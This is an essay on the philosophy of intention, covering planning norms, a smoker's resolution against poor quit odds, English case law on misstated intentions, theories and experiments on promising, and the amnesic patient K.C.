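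Hinchman also distinguishes two kinds of authority that the planner claims. When she judges that Friday is the right day, she claims *deliberative* authority, and other people can challenge her to justify that judgment. When she commits herself to act on it, she claims *executive* authority over her own later conduct, and the test is whether she can make sense of it to herself. This suggests that her colleague has more right to ask why she chose Friday than to insist that she keep a plan she made only with herself.

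Joseph Raz, Niko Kolodny and Sergio Tenenbaum doubt that intentions have norms of their own. They think the apparent requirements on intentions are just reasons for acting in one way or another. On this view, the analyst should have sent the report because it mattered more than the lake, and she is at fault for nothing else.

The sceptics can also ask whether, on Friday at two, the lake really was worth 8 or only seemed to be. If it only seemed to be, she had more reason to send the report all along, and we can explain her mistake without a norm of persistence. If it really was worth 8, it is hard to see why she should have stayed at her desk. Holton could reply that this doesn't help her at two o'clock, when she can't tell the difference, whereas a habit of not reconsidering does. But the sceptics can agree that the habit is useful, because they deny only that she violates a further requirement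 whenever she departs from it.

The norm is easier to test on a case without temptation. Suppose Thursday and Friday are equally good days to send the report, and nobody is waiting for it. The analyst picks Friday, then switches to Thursday for no reason. If there is a norm of persistence, she has violated it, but it is hard to say what she did wrong. If she switched every hour, something would clearly be wrong, but she would also be wasting her time and might never send the report, which are ordinary reasons to stop. This case seems to favour the sceptics, though it does not count against the value of settled plans.

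Russell (2021), in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, argues that we can explain how people coordinate their own conduct over time without supposing that intention is a mental state. If so, a norm of persistence can't be a requirement to keep a certain mental state.

When the analyst gets back from the lake, her colleague may protest, "But you said you would send it!" If there is a norm of persistence, she made a mistake, and would have made it even if she had never told him her plan. Without such a norm, he can still ask why going to the lake was worth it and complain that he believed her.

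## A smoker vows to quit against the odds: stating a plan the evidence tells against

On New Year's Day a woman who has smoked for twenty years tells her partner, "I will stop smoking." She means it, but she also knows that most people who say this are soon smoking again, and that she has already failed three times. Her partner needs to know whether she will do it, because he has found a flat they both like. The lease starts in July, and the landlord keeps the deposit if a tenant smokes.

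The US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP) puts successful quitting at 11.4% for 2024 (confidence interval 10.2% to 12.6%). According to ODPHP's *Increase successful quit attempts in adults who smoke*, the figure counts adults who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives, don't smoke now, and last smoked between six months and a year ago. It divides them by everyone who stopped in the past year plus all current smokers who started at least two years ago. Because that group includes smokers who never tried to stop, the figure is not the share of attempts that succeed.

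ODPHP also estimates that 54.9% of smokers tried to stop that year. Dividing 11.4 by 54.9 suggests that about one in five of those who tried had succeeded. This estimate is rough, because someone who stopped in the last few months counts as having tried but not yet as having succeeded. Practice Nurse's *Tobacco bill must be backed with support for smokers to quit* (2026) gives a higher rate, 29%, for Great Britain in 2025. But ASH's *Over a million quit smoking in 2025* explains that the survey behind that rate counts anyone who is still not smoking when asked as a success, however recently they stopped.

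Suppose, then, that the smoker has a 20% chance.

### "I will stop" and "I will probably fail"

In *Evidence and agency* (2015), Marušić asks what people should believe when they resolve to do something they know is difficult. If the smoker believes she will quit, she believes something her evidence makes unlikely. If she believes she will probably fail, it is hard to see how she can sincerely say she will quit. Yet people often make such resolutions, and we don't usually consider them irrational or dishonest.

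The cyclist who may forget the bookshop faced a milder version of the problem. He could say "I'm planning to stop there, but I may forget", since forgetting would be something that happened to him. But if the smoker is smoking again in July, she will have bought and lit the cigarettes herself. "I'm going to quit, but I'll probably buy a packet in March" sounds as if she hasn't made up her mind. Marušić and Schwenkler call the cyclist's intention partial, but that description doesn't fit the smoker, who has firmly decided to quit.

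Non-cognitivists can say that she intends to stop without believing that she will. But on Bratman's theory she can't rationally intend to stop if she believes outright that she won't. With a 20% chance of quitting, she is close to believing this. Few people would object if she said "It won't win" about a horse with the same odds. A planning theorist therefore has to explain why she should leave the question open rather than conclude that she will fail. In any case, her partner asked whether she will be smoking in July, not what she intends.

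### Grice's complaint and Paul's inference

H. P. Grice's phrase "licensed wishful thinking" seems to fit the smoker better than it fits most people who make decisions, because her evidence points the other way. His argument against treating her decision as a belief runs roughly as follows:

1. No one may form a belief about what she will do without sufficient prior evidence.
2. When the smoker decides to stop, she doesn't have sufficient evidence that she will.
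3. If deciding to stop meant coming to believe that she will, she would be breaking this rule.
4. But she is doing nothing wrong by deciding to stop.
5. So deciding to stop is not the same as coming to believe that she will.

Grice concludes that there must be a state of will that involves no belief, from which she infers what she is going to do.

Sarah Paul thinks Daniel infers from his decision that he will be at the wedding, but she allows for exceptions. In the 3:16 AM interview *How Far Do You Have to Go Before It's a Crime*, she says people can fail to know what they will do if they have evidence that their abilities, circumstances or willpower won't be enough. The smoker has such evidence, since she has failed three times. On Paul's view, the smoker has made a genuine decision but shouldn't infer from it that she will stop. She should tell her partner, "I've decided to stop, and this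 is my fourth try." He can then work out her chances from almost the same evidence she has.

This advice is honest and lets her be fully resolved. The usual complaint is that it makes her a spectator of her own life. *Alienation or Regress* (2020) argues that inferential accounts of how agents know their own actions either leave agents alienated or lead to a vicious regress. The smoker's case illustrates the worry about alienation. If she wonders whether she will accept a cigarette at a party in March, she can consult her record, as her partner would, but at the party she will still have to decide whether to accept it. Paul can reply that refusing cigarettes and estimating how often she will manage to are separate tasks, and that a low estimate doesn't excuse her from trying. That seems right, though it may be hard to keep both up for six months.

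### Evidence that arrives with the decision

Gilbert Harman and David Velleman weaken the first step of Grice's argument. They allow a person to get the evidence at the same time as she forms the belief, provided that she knows her intention will be effective, as in Velleman's example of the man who takes a walk. If the smoker decides to open a window, she knows that her decision will work, so she has good evidence that the window will soon be open.

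Deciding to stop smoking also gives her new evidence, but not enough for her to *know* that her intention will be effective. Suppose that in December, when she had no plan to stop, she had a 2% chance of being off cigarettes by July, and that deciding to stop raised it to 20%. Her decision made success ten times as likely, but she will still probably fail. So Harman and Velleman's reply answers Grice's objection for ordinary decisions, but it doesn't entitle her to tell her partner "I will stop."

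She could try to get round this by claiming only "I am quitting", which may be true as soon as she refuses her first cigarette. Some philosophers suggest that intentions are only about what is already in progress. Anscombe warns against a similar "false avenue of escape", the view that people really do, in the intentional sense, whatever they think they are doing. The smoker's partner also can't rely on "I am quitting" when he signs the lease, because it can be true in January even if she is smoking in July.

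Rae Langton objects that Harman and Velleman allow too much. Someone at the edge of a wide chasm might have no evidence that she can jump it, but know that believing she can would get her across. She would meet their condition, yet believing seems more like an act of faith than a response to evidence. The smoker would be in a similar position if a hypnotist told her, truthfully, that his method works for everyone who is convinced that it will. It isn't clear that she could convince herself for that reason, or that it would be rational to. People also don't normally decide to do things this way.

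Kieran Setiya tries to explain what the jumper lacks. He accepts that beliefs generally need prior evidence but thinks intentions are sometimes exempt, for example when a person knows how to do what she intends. The jumper doesn't know how to clear the chasm, but most people know how to open a window, so they may believe they will open it as soon as they decide to.

It is less clear whether the smoker knows how to stop. She knows how to refuse a cigarette, and she has shown three times that she can go without for a while. But she has never lasted six months, and that may require other skills, such as getting through a bad week at work without smoking. She could learn some of these. Counselling and medication both make success more likely, especially together, according to *Adult Smoking Cessation*, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention report by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues.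 In 2022, only 38.3% of those who tried to quit used either, and 5.3% used both.

On Setiya's view, then, her partner should ask "How are you going to do it?" If she has no better answer than she had the last three times, she shouldn't tell him she will quit. But know-how can't be all that matters to him, because a nicotine patch may greatly improve her chances without teaching her anything.

### What is up to her

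Marušić thinks all these replies use evidence to settle a question that the smoker should decide herself. On his account, she can rationally believe that she will stop without knowing that her intention will be effective, as long as she knows that carrying it out is up to her.

Suppose the smoker has also entered a draw in which 100 people are competing for 20 places on a free course. Her chance of getting a place is 20%, the same as her chance of quitting. It would be silly for her to decide that she will win the draw, however much she needs the course, because nothing she does will affect the result. But whether she smokes depends on what she does each time she wants a cigarette. Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Agency and Evidence* (2022) that it is a mistake to treat something that is up to us like the outcome of a lottery, but that it would also be a mistake to ignore the evidence.

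Marušić and Schwenkler defend the claim by saying that if an action is up to an agent, evidence about whether she will do it is bound to be inconclusive. The smoker's belief about July has no fact to match that is independent of her decisions. This is true but doesn't settle the matter, because inconclusive evidence can still make one answer much more likely than another. A bookmaker who used the 20% figure to set odds on her would profit from it, even though she could prove him wrong.

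They also deny that intentions are leaps of faith like the jumper's, since the smoker has to *make* her belief true by refusing cigarettes. That difference is real, but the smoker is worse off in one respect. She may fail however firmly she believes she will quit, whereas the jumper knows that she will get across if she believes she will.

Marušić thinks the smoker should use the evidence to judge how difficult stopping will be, rather than to predict whether she will stop. Following Sartre, he describes two mistakes she could make as forms of bad faith. She might refuse to make a resolution because she can't predict that she will keep it, which treats her future conduct as outside her control. Or she might assume that making the resolution is enough. To avoid both mistakes, she has to ask whether stopping is worth the difficulty, and then plan for the hard parts.

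But a task can be difficult without being likely to fail. Four removal men may find it hard to get a piano upstairs and still be certain to manage it. If the smoker thinks only about how hard quitting will be, she may decide to rely on willpower, without patches or counselling, because she would be prouder of quitting that way. This looks like a bad plan *because* it will probably fail, which is the thought that Marušić wants her to set aside. He allows that she may sometimes need to look at herself as an observer would to choose the right precautions. But once she has, it is hard to see why she should disregard what she learned when her partner asks about July.

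Good precautions probably make Marušić's view unnecessary for many resolutions, but not for all. If the smoker gets counselling and asks her friends not to smoke around her, her three earlier failures are weaker evidence about this attempt, and she may no longer be believing against the evidence. But suppose the precautions double her chance of success from 20% to 40%. She has done everything anyone could reasonably ask, and she is still more likely to fail than to succeed. Marušić would let her say "I will stop", while Paul and Harman would not.

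### Difficult, impossible, or not up to her

Marušić doesn't permit the smoker to vow just anything. In another interview, 3:16 AM's *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, he says promising the difficult is very different from promising the impossible, because what is impossible is not up to us. She can resolve not to smoke again, but she can't resolve never to *want* a cigarette again, because she can't prevent a craving by deciding not to have it. If she told her partner that she would never be tempted, she would be making a prediction and would need evidence for it.

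It is harder to say whether stopping is difficult or impossible for her. VanFrank and colleagues describe tobacco dependence as a chronic, relapsing condition driven by nicotine addiction. If addiction sometimes leaves people unable to resist, then for some smokers the decision is not wholly theirs. One in five succeeds, which shows that stopping is possible for some people but not that it is possible for her. Her past failures don't settle the question either, because she would have the same record whether she couldn't resist or could have but didn't. Marušić's account requires her to know that stopping is up to her, and she may be unsure of that.

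The figures also reflect both smokers' resolve and the obstacles they face. VanFrank and colleagues report that in 2022, 16.8% of smokers with a graduate degree had recently succeeded in quitting, compared with 4.0% of those who had left school without a diploma. Graduates are unlikely to be four times as determined, and some of the gap probably reflects money, stress and access to treatment. They also note that shortages and recalls had reduced prescriptions of medication for quitting.

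Paul treats evidence about circumstances and evidence about willpower alike, since either can undermine the inference from "I intend to" to "I will". For Marušić, the two call for different responses. Suppose the smoker learns that her pharmacy has run out of the only drug that has ever helped her. She can't decide that there will be more in stock, so she has to predict whether there will be and plan accordingly. If she remembers instead that she gave in at a party last year, she can decide not to give in this time, or not to go to parties until the summer.

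The distinction is more useful to her than to her partner. He can't decide how she will behave at a party, so for him her weakness for party cigarettes is as much a fact about the world as the pharmacy's empty shelf.

### Signing the lease

Marušić accepts that a bookmaker should go by the smoker's record, but thinks someone close to her can trust her instead. For her partner, this means accepting her answer rather than working out his own. He needs some reason to think she is trustworthy, but Marušić says being trustworthy is not the same as being reliable. If it were, her partner would have to go back to counting her failed attempts.

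This fits how we talk about trust, but Marušić doesn't explain well enough how the partner is supposed to tell whether she is trustworthy. The partner could consider whether she is honest, how seriously she takes the lease and whether she has kept other hard resolutions, but all of these are also evidence about whether she will stop. He seems to be ignoring something relevant if he leaves out her three failures, but if he includes them, he is doing much the same as the bookmaker, with more information and goodwill.

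Whichever theory is right, he can fairly ask her, "What makes you think you'll manage it this time?" On Marušić's view, she may answer that stopping matters more to her than it did before, and explain what she will do at parties. She needn't produce evidence that people like her usually succeed. But she owes him an account of the difficulty, including her three earlier attempts, because he may lose the deposit. She can give it without taking back what she said. She can sensibly say "I will stop, but it's going to be very hard," but not "I will stop, but I probably won't." From her admission that it will be hard and her record, he can work out the odds and ask the landlord for a later start date.

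## A company misstates what it will do with investors' money: sincerity, reliance and promises

The smoker means what she says, though her partner may lose a deposit by relying on it. In the early 1880s, a company's directors invited the public to lend it money and misrepresented how they planned to use it. Their prospectus said the loan was for completing alterations to the company's buildings, buying horses and vans, and developing its supply of fish. According to Quimbee's *Edgington v. Fitzmaurice*, a man named Edgington lent £1,500, lost money by it and sued the directors for deceit. Lawyers still cite the English Court of Appeal's decision in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885) on whether someone can lie by stating an intention.

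Apart from its stated plans, the company urgently needed cash to pay debts. It owed £5,000 to its bankers, £5,000 on a second mortgage and large sums to tradesmen. It also had to pay £3,500 in instalments on its main mortgage before April 1884, or the lender would call in the whole £21,500. The directors had considered all this at the meeting where they adopted the prospectus, and the three judges concluded that the directors wanted the loan to pay these debts.

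To win, Edgington had to show that the directors had made a false statement of *fact*, that they knew it was false or didn't care, that they meant people to act on it, and that he had acted on it and lost money as a result. The directors replied that they had stated only an intention, and that nobody is liable merely for failing to carry one out. Lord Justice Cotton agreed that they had stated an intention but held that they had also stated a fact. Lord Justice Bowen said that a person's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". Intentions are harder to prove, but the directors' own answers under cross-examination satisfied him.

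They also argued that the second mortgage had largely paid for building work, so paying it off amounted to spending the loan on the buildings. Lord Justice Fry rejected this because they had said in the prospectus that they had already spent a large sum on the buildings and would use the new money to improve them *further*.

Cotton thought the directors must have expected the company to prosper and repay the loan, since they had lent it their own money. So their forecast was apparently honest, and they were liable only for misstating what they wanted the money for.

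Fry thought the directors knew that their statement was false, while Bowen said only that they had made it recklessly enough to count as fraud. Directors can be reckless about their own intentions, even though people are supposed to know what they intend without looking for evidence. A board can approve a paragraph about horses and vans without any member asking himself whether he wants the money for that. Anna, who sincerely says that she will end her affair, may also be wrong about what she intends, but she isn't dishonest or careless, so nobody could successfully sue her for deceit.

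The directors' last argument was that Edgington had misled himself. He admitted that he would not have lent without his mistaken belief that the loan gave him a charge on the company's property. The judges held that the false statement didn't have to be his only reason for lending, as long as it contributed. Bowen thought that the first thing anyone asks before lending money is what the borrower wants it for. Cotton said the answer matters because people lend more readily to a borrower who doesn't need the money for existing debts. Edgington was therefore using the stated plan as evidence about the company's present health as well as its future.

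### Insincerity, inability and bad luck

Suppose instead that the directors meant to buy the vans when they issued the prospectus in March, and that in May the bank unexpectedly demanded its £5,000 and they paid it out of the loan. Edgington ends up with the same bonds in the same struggling company, but he can't sue for deceit, because what the directors told him in March about their purposes was true. He can still ask them why they changed the plan, and if they had contracted to spend the money on vans, he can sue for breach.

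Lord Wilberforce made the same distinction in *British Airways Board v Taylor* (1976) between a promise about the future, which may be kept or broken, and a statement of existing fact, which may be true or false. He accepted that a statement of intention can be a statement of fact, but warned against using this point to treat every promise as a statement of fact.

Damages for a misstated intention are measured differently from damages for a broken promise. Estates Gazette's *A lender was entitled to damages* describes a 2017 case about a loan to Charlton Athletic, in which the lender recovered enough to put him in the position he would have been in if he had known the truth before lending. If Edgington would have kept his £1,500 had he known the truth, he can recover what he lost of it. He can't claim the profit the vans would have earned, though he might have been able to if the directors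 had promised to buy them.

Judges have also asked whether someone who states an intention implies that they can carry it out. Estates Gazette's *Lewin v Barratt Homes Ltd* reports a case in which a developer showed buyers designs for houses. The court held that the developer had implied that it intended to build to those designs and was able to. Estates Gazette's *You don’t have to tell a lie to break a contract* says that a promise is a misleading statement of fact only if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it or has no reasonable grounds for believing that he can. The second condition resembles the demand for grounds that Grice's listener made about the concert. But the judges treat it as something a speaker implies in addition to the intention, so they don't have to decide whether the intention itself includes a belief.

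The Court of Appeal's *Limit No. 2 Limited v AXA Versicherung AG* (2008) came closer to the philosophers' dispute. In July 1996, brokers for a group of Lloyd's insurers were seeking a reinsurer for some of the risks of building and operating oil rigs. They wrote on a fax cover sheet that the insurers would not normally cover construction unless the client bore at least the first £500,000 of a loss. The insurers' underwriter, Mr O'Farrell, had obtained such terms in the past, but he admitted at trial that by then he no longer expected to. The insurers' barrister argued that he had still *intended* to get them if he could.

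This is roughly how a non-cognitivist describes the cyclist, who intends to stop at the bookshop without expecting to. Lord Justice Longmore called it casuistry. O'Farrell had accepted under cross-examination first that he couldn't expect to keep getting those terms, and then that he hadn't intended to insist on them.

The judge didn't need to assume that nobody can intend what he doesn't expect to do, though he may seem to have assumed it. O'Farrell was ready to accept smaller deductibles (the client's share of a loss) whenever the market required it. Unlike the cyclist, who turns down a drink so that he can reach the shop, O'Farrell wasn't turning down business. On Bratman's theory, he preferred large deductibles but had no plan to insist on them.

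O'Farrell had acted in good faith and had never seen the cover sheet. But the reinsurers could withdraw from the 1996 contract, because the brokers spoke for the insurers and had stated an intention that the insurers didn't have. So a speaker who is honest but wrong about an intention may avoid liability for deceit and still lose the contract. A similar question about who answers for a statement arises when a company's chatbot misstates the company's terms.

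### When a speaker has to say that she has changed her mind

In *Traill v Baring* (1864), an insurer seeking reinsurance said it intended to keep a third of the risk itself, but changed its mind before the cover began. Lord Justice Turner held that a person whose statement leads someone else to take some course must tell them if he knows that circumstances have since changed in a way that may affect what they do, and they don't know. Otherwise the court won't hold them to the bargain. Such a change matters to a reinsurer because an insurer that keeps a third of a risk has its own money at stake.

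*Wales v Wadham* (1977) was decided the other way. A wife had told her husband that she didn't intend to remarry. He later agreed to pay her £13,000 from his half of their house to settle her financial claims. By then she had changed her mind but didn't tell him, and she remarried soon after the divorce became final. Maintenance payments normally end when a former wife remarries, so he thought he had paid too much and asked the court to undo the agreement. The court refused. The judge found that the husband had considered that she might remarry when he made the offer, and that he had himself concealed that he was already living with someone else.

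The House of Lords criticised part of this decision in 1985, when it set aside another couple's settlement because the wife had kept quiet about a relevant fact. But the duty it enforced is to give the *court* the information it needs to approve a fair settlement. That duty applies even to a spouse who has never mentioned her plans, so it isn't a duty to correct a stated intention. In a later case reported by i-law, a wife told her husband, who kept asking, that she had no desire or intention to remarry. She accepted £125,000 and married in 2006. The Court of Appeal refused by two to one to reopen the settlement, and the majority treated what she had said as a statement of her intention at the time.

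A dispute between a landlord and a business tenant helps to explain why *Traill* and *Wales* had different outcomes. Estates Gazette's *Inclusive Technology v Williamson* reports that the landlord wrote in June 2006 that he needed the tenant's two units empty at the end of January to refurbish them. The law let him refuse a new lease on that ground. He confirmed the plan in August. By October he had put the work off indefinitely and told his agent to market the units, but he didn't tell the tenant. On 29 November the tenant signed a lease on a more expensive building nearby, and in December it moved out.

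The trial judge found no misrepresentation, because the letter was accurate when the landlord wrote it and he hadn't said that he would never change his mind or that he would report it if he did. The landlord explained that he had thought the notice could not be withdrawn, and the judge believed him. The Court of Appeal accepted that he was honest but held that he should have told the tenant he had changed his mind. Lord Justice Hughes pointed out that the landlord was free to do so, because he hadn't promised to refurbish, and that he didn't have to report every alternative he looked into. But he had to correct what he had said once he knew it was no longer true.

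The compensation depended on what the tenant would have done if it had known. The new building cost £53,000 a year. The tenant had offered £45,000 to stay in the old units, and the judges thought the landlord would have accepted it. The loss was therefore £8,000 a year for six years, or £48,000 before a deduction for early payment. The tenant had asked for £90,000, arguing that a fair rent for the old units was £38,000.

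Hughes contrasted the landlord with the wife in *Wales*. The landlord's statement was useful to the tenant only if it still held when the lease ran out, so the tenant could reasonably keep relying on it until then. The wife had spoken to try to save her marriage, not to reach a settlement, and few people would assume that such a remark continued to describe her plans.

Even a statement of intention made for business purposes eventually loses its effect. The reinsurers in the oil rig case had renewed their contract in February 1998 and wanted to withdraw from the renewal too. Longmore held that what the brokers had said about the insurers' intentions in July 1996 no longer counted nineteen months later, because intentions can always change and so could the market. He also worried that if stated intentions lasted until someone corrected them, judges would be enforcing promises that nobody had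 made a contract to keep.

### The same words as a plan and as a promise

On Monday, Colin tells some colleagues about his weekend plans: "I'm driving the van to Leeds on Saturday." On Tuesday one of them, Ruth, tells him she has to get a wardrobe to Leeds on Saturday. She can hire a van for £60 if she books by Thursday, or for £150 if she waits until Saturday. "Can I count on you to take it?" she asks. "Yes," he says. "I'm driving the van to Leeds on Saturday."

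Colin's words on Monday expressed a plan. Suppose Ruth never asked her question. On Wednesday, Colin no longer feels like going, but he hears from someone else that she is counting on his van. T. M. Scanlon's *principle of loss prevention*, from *What We Owe to Each Other*, covers this kind of case. If you have intentionally or negligently led someone to expect that you will do something, and have good reason to think she will suffer a significant loss if you don't, you must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. Colin may not have been negligent, since he was only talking about his weekend. But if he was, he can meet his duty by warning Ruth before Thursday. If he forgets to, he can pay the extra £90 or drive to Leeds.

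Colin made a promise on Tuesday, although he didn't use the word. Scanlon's *principle of fidelity* applies when one person deliberately leads another to expect that he will do something, knowing that she wants to be assured of it and aiming to assure her, and both of them understand this. He must then do it unless she releases him or he has some special justification. Colin may have one if his daughter falls ill on Saturday, but not if he merely doesn't feel like going, even if he warns Ruth on Wednesday.

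The promise gives Ruth more than a warning would. If Colin warns her in time, she pays £60, which is what she would have paid if he had never mentioned Leeds. She has lost nothing by relying on him, so the principle of loss prevention gives her no further claim on him. But she is £60 worse off than if he keeps his word. After Tuesday she can tell him that she still wants the lift, or release him from the promise.

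Scanlon thinks people have good reason to want such a principle because they often want to be sure that something will happen, not just to be warned in time if it won't. The principle isn't unfair to Colin, since he could have told Ruth on Tuesday that he wasn't certain.

Ruth may not be able to enforce her claim in court. The High Court of Australia considered a letter telling a man called Carr that a company would issue certain shares if he signed some documents. It held that this was a promise and not a representation of fact, so he couldn't sue for deceit. He might have sued for breach of contract if he had given something in return. In *Jorden v Money* (1854), a young man married relying on a creditor's repeated statements that she would never enforce his debt. The House of Lords let her enforce it. According to Judy Legal's *Elizabeth Maddison v John Alderson*, the rule that stops people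 from going back on what they have led others to believe covers existing facts, not promises about the future. So a speaker who lies about a plan may owe damages, while one who sincerely makes a promise and breaks it may owe nothing in law. Ruth gave Colin nothing in return for his promise, so her claim is probably only a moral one.

### Promises to people who don't believe them

Suppose the smoker now promises her partner that she will stop. He accepts the promise but, knowing her record, doesn't expect her to keep it. If the duty to keep a promise comes from expectations, it isn't clear that she has that duty. Scanlon's principle applies only if she has good reason to believe she has assured him, and she has no such reason. Yet if she is smoking again in March, it would be a poor defence to say that he never believed her.

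Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace raise a different difficulty, that the explanation may be circular. Ruth expects Colin to drive to Leeds partly because she thinks his promise obliges him to. If he is obliged only because she expects it, the obligation and the expectation explain each other. Scanlon can reply that Colin's words and manner already give her some reason to expect the lift, but then it is hard to say what the promise added.

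Liberman, in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, looks for the source of the duty in the state of mind that a promise expresses. This can't be an ordinary intention, because someone who intends to see a friend's band for want of anything better to do may fairly drop the plan when something better comes up. It is a *resolution*, an intention that the speaker means to keep in spite of temptation and better offers. The argument goes roughly as follows:

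1. To promise to do something is to express a resolution to do it, on condition that the other person accepts.
2. Someone who has such a resolution is rationally and morally committed to acting on it, unless she has a good excuse.
3. Anyone who publicly expresses a state of mind must act as that state would require, whether or not she is really in it.
4. So anyone who promises to do something must do it, unless she has a good excuse, even if the promise was insincere.

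On this view, the smoker owes it to her partner to stop, whatever he expects, because she has told him that she is resolved to. A con man who never meant to repay a loan owes the money for the same reason. Liberman compares him to someone who says "I forgive you" without meaning it but must still stop blaming the other person.

Liberman defends the second step with a series of cases about mowing an elderly neighbour's lawn. If you secretly resolve to do it and then don't bother, you are irrational but wrong nobody. If you announce your resolution in front of the neighbour and his gardener, you owe both of them a warning if you change your mind. But if you say that you will mow the lawn only as long as the neighbour continues to agree, you let him decide whether the plan goes ahead. If he does continue to agree, a warning may no longer be enough for him, although it is still enough for the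 gardener.

This describes well how a plan becomes a promise, but resolutions seem too easy to give up. Liberman allows someone who has resolved to have Thai food for lunch to go for pizza instead if an old friend unexpectedly invites her. If she had promised to have lunch with *you* at the Thai restaurant, she couldn't leave you there for the same reason. Liberman can say that the rest of her duty comes from your expectations or from the harm to you, since the theory is meant to explain only a weak duty that all promises share. But the theory must still explain why you can release her from even that weak duty and the old friend can't.

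The third step may also depend on expectations more than Liberman suggests. Liberman argues that listeners can't read minds and that it would be unfair if they couldn't take what people say at face value. That sounds like a reason to protect people who rely on what others tell them, which is what Scanlon's principles do.

In *So Close and Yet So Far*, Salice and Massin (2025) discuss two philosophers who reject both approaches. Adolf Reinach and Margaret Gilbert hold that a promise always creates an obligation to the person who receives it, and gives her alone the standing to demand that the speaker keep it. If Colin's duty came from a general moral principle, they argue, anyone would have the same standing to insist that he drive to Leeds. Scanlon can answer that his principle gives Ruth a special place, because only her consent releases Colin. But this explains why she can release him better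 than it explains why only she can insist. Gilbert traces Ruth's claim to a joint commitment between Ruth and Colin. Reinach thinks the claim needs no further explanation, because creating claims is simply what promises do.

### Experiments on keeping one's word

Economists have tested whether people keep their word because others expect them to, or because they gave it. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had pairs of strangers play a game once for money. If player A opted out, each got $5. If A opted in, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, with A getting $12 unless it came up one. Rolling cost B $4 and was worth $10 to A on average. When the players couldn't communicate, 20 of 45 Bs (44%) chose to roll. When B could first send A a message, 28 of 42 (67%) did.

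The players also guessed what the others were expecting, and Bs who thought As expected them to roll were more likely to do so. Charness and Dufwenberg concluded that people feel guilty about letting others down, and that a promise works by raising the expectations they would disappoint by breaking it. But it is unclear whether the Bs' guesses influenced their decisions or the reverse, because a B who has already decided to roll may assume that everyone expects it.

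Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) separated the two explanations by switching partners. Players exchanged messages before they knew who would choose whether to roll. Vanberg then gave half the choosers a new partner, who had exchanged messages with somebody else. The choosers knew about the switch and could read what their new partners had been told, but the partners didn't know they had been switched. A partner who had received a promise therefore still expected the chooser to roll. Choosers who had made a promise and kept the same partner rolled 73% of the time. Those whose new partner had a promise from somebody else rolled only 54% of the time, although they believed their partners expected a roll about as strongly.

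This is good evidence against the idea that people simply dislike disappointing others' expectations. But it doesn't count against Scanlon, whose principles concern only expectations the speaker has created, because a chooser with a new partner hadn't led that partner to expect anything.

Later experiments suggest that both motives are real. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) varied the chance that the person making a promise would be able to keep it, and so how much the recipient could expect. People who turned out to be able to keep their promises did so more often when the recipient had had more reason to rely on them. Dorothee Mischkowski, Rebecca Stone and Stremitzer (2019) used written scenarios instead of a game, and found that having promised and being relied on each made a separate difference, and that expectations mattered more when a promise had created them. Their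 participants, though, were judging imaginary cases with no money at stake.

Wording also matters. In a 2010 experiment, Charness and Dufwenberg allowed B to send only a ready-made promise to roll, and this was much less effective than messages in B's own words. Their original study counted any statement of an intention to roll as a promise, so its figures don't show whether "I promise to roll" binds people more than "I will roll". In a game that both players understand, saying "I will" may be a way of promising, as it was when Colin answered Ruth.

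### Whether the directors needed a belief

The judges in Edgington's case could reach the same verdict on any of the three views of intention. A strong cognitivist can say that the directors claimed to have a practical belief that they would spend the money on vans, when they had no such belief. A non-cognitivist can say that they claimed to have a plan they didn't have. Either way, they misstated what was in their minds when they issued the prospectus.

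If the honest directors who change course in May said "We will buy vans" in March, strong cognitivism implies that they asserted something about the future that turned out to be false. Someone misled by an honest but false statement of fact can often get out of a contract, as the reinsurers did. If judges treated the directors' assertion the same way, an investor could withdraw whenever an honest plan failed, and every business plan would become something like a guarantee. Judges avoid this by asking only whether the statement of intention was true in March. A strong cognitivist needn't object, but has to accept that the directors vouched for more than the law will hold them to.

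The landlord's duty to correct himself depended on the tenant's belief that the work would go ahead, which was why the tenant left. Whether the landlord's own intention had been a belief did not affect what the tenant would lose by relying on it, or how easily the landlord could have written another letter.

A promise doesn't seem to require the speaker to believe that she will keep it either. If the smoker promises in January to stop, her partner can fairly complain if she is smoking in July, even if she doubted that she would succeed. But her promise gives him little evidence that she will stop. Vanberg's results suggest that promising may make her try harder, though giving up $4 once is much easier than refusing cigarettes for six months, and the landlord will keep the deposit whether or not she broke her word.

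## A patient who cannot remember his plans: intention without memory

The smoker will still know in July what she told her partner in January, but Kent Cochrane, a Canadian whom researchers called K.C., could not have relied on knowing what he had said six months earlier. A motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was 30, left him unable to recall any event from his own life, and afterwards he retained very little new information unless he encountered it repeatedly.

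Suppose K.C. hears on Monday that his cousin Claire's birthday is the next day, and he says, "I will phone her tomorrow." The cousin and the conversation are imaginary, but K.C. was a real patient who took part in research for nearly three decades before he died in 2014. We can infer a good deal from the results about what he could have meant.

### Remembering, imagining and choosing

Gao, Keith and colleagues (2020) review K.C.'s case in *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory*. He kept many of his abilities. He had an average IQ, did well on tests of abstract reasoning, played chess and worked in a library. He could name people in family photographs whom he had known before the accident, but he couldn't describe anything that had happened on the occasions pictured. When researchers asked him to recognise events from his own life, he did no better than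 chance. He had largely kept his memory for facts, which psychologists call *semantic* memory, but had lost his memory for personal experiences, which they call *episodic* memory. Scans after his death showed that his right and left hippocampi, which people need to form and keep episodic memories, were 91% and 83% smaller than those of healthy people his age.

K.C. couldn't picture his future either. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) reprints a conversation from the 1980s in which the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day. After fifteen seconds, he said that he didn't know. When Tulving asked what his state of mind was while he tried to think about it, K.C. answered, "Blank, I guess." He compared it to looking for a chair in an empty room.

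Some researchers conclude from such cases that people with severe amnesia live in a permanent present. *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients*, a report on other people with amnesia, describes their constant awareness of past and future as altered. Craver and colleagues think this view conflates several abilities, most of which K.C. still had. He put 10 of 15 events from his life in the right order on a timeline, and four of the five he misplaced were events he didn't know about. He said that people can change the future "by doing different things" but can't change the past. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the lowest percentile for living for present pleasures, and his score for orientation towards the future was among his highest.

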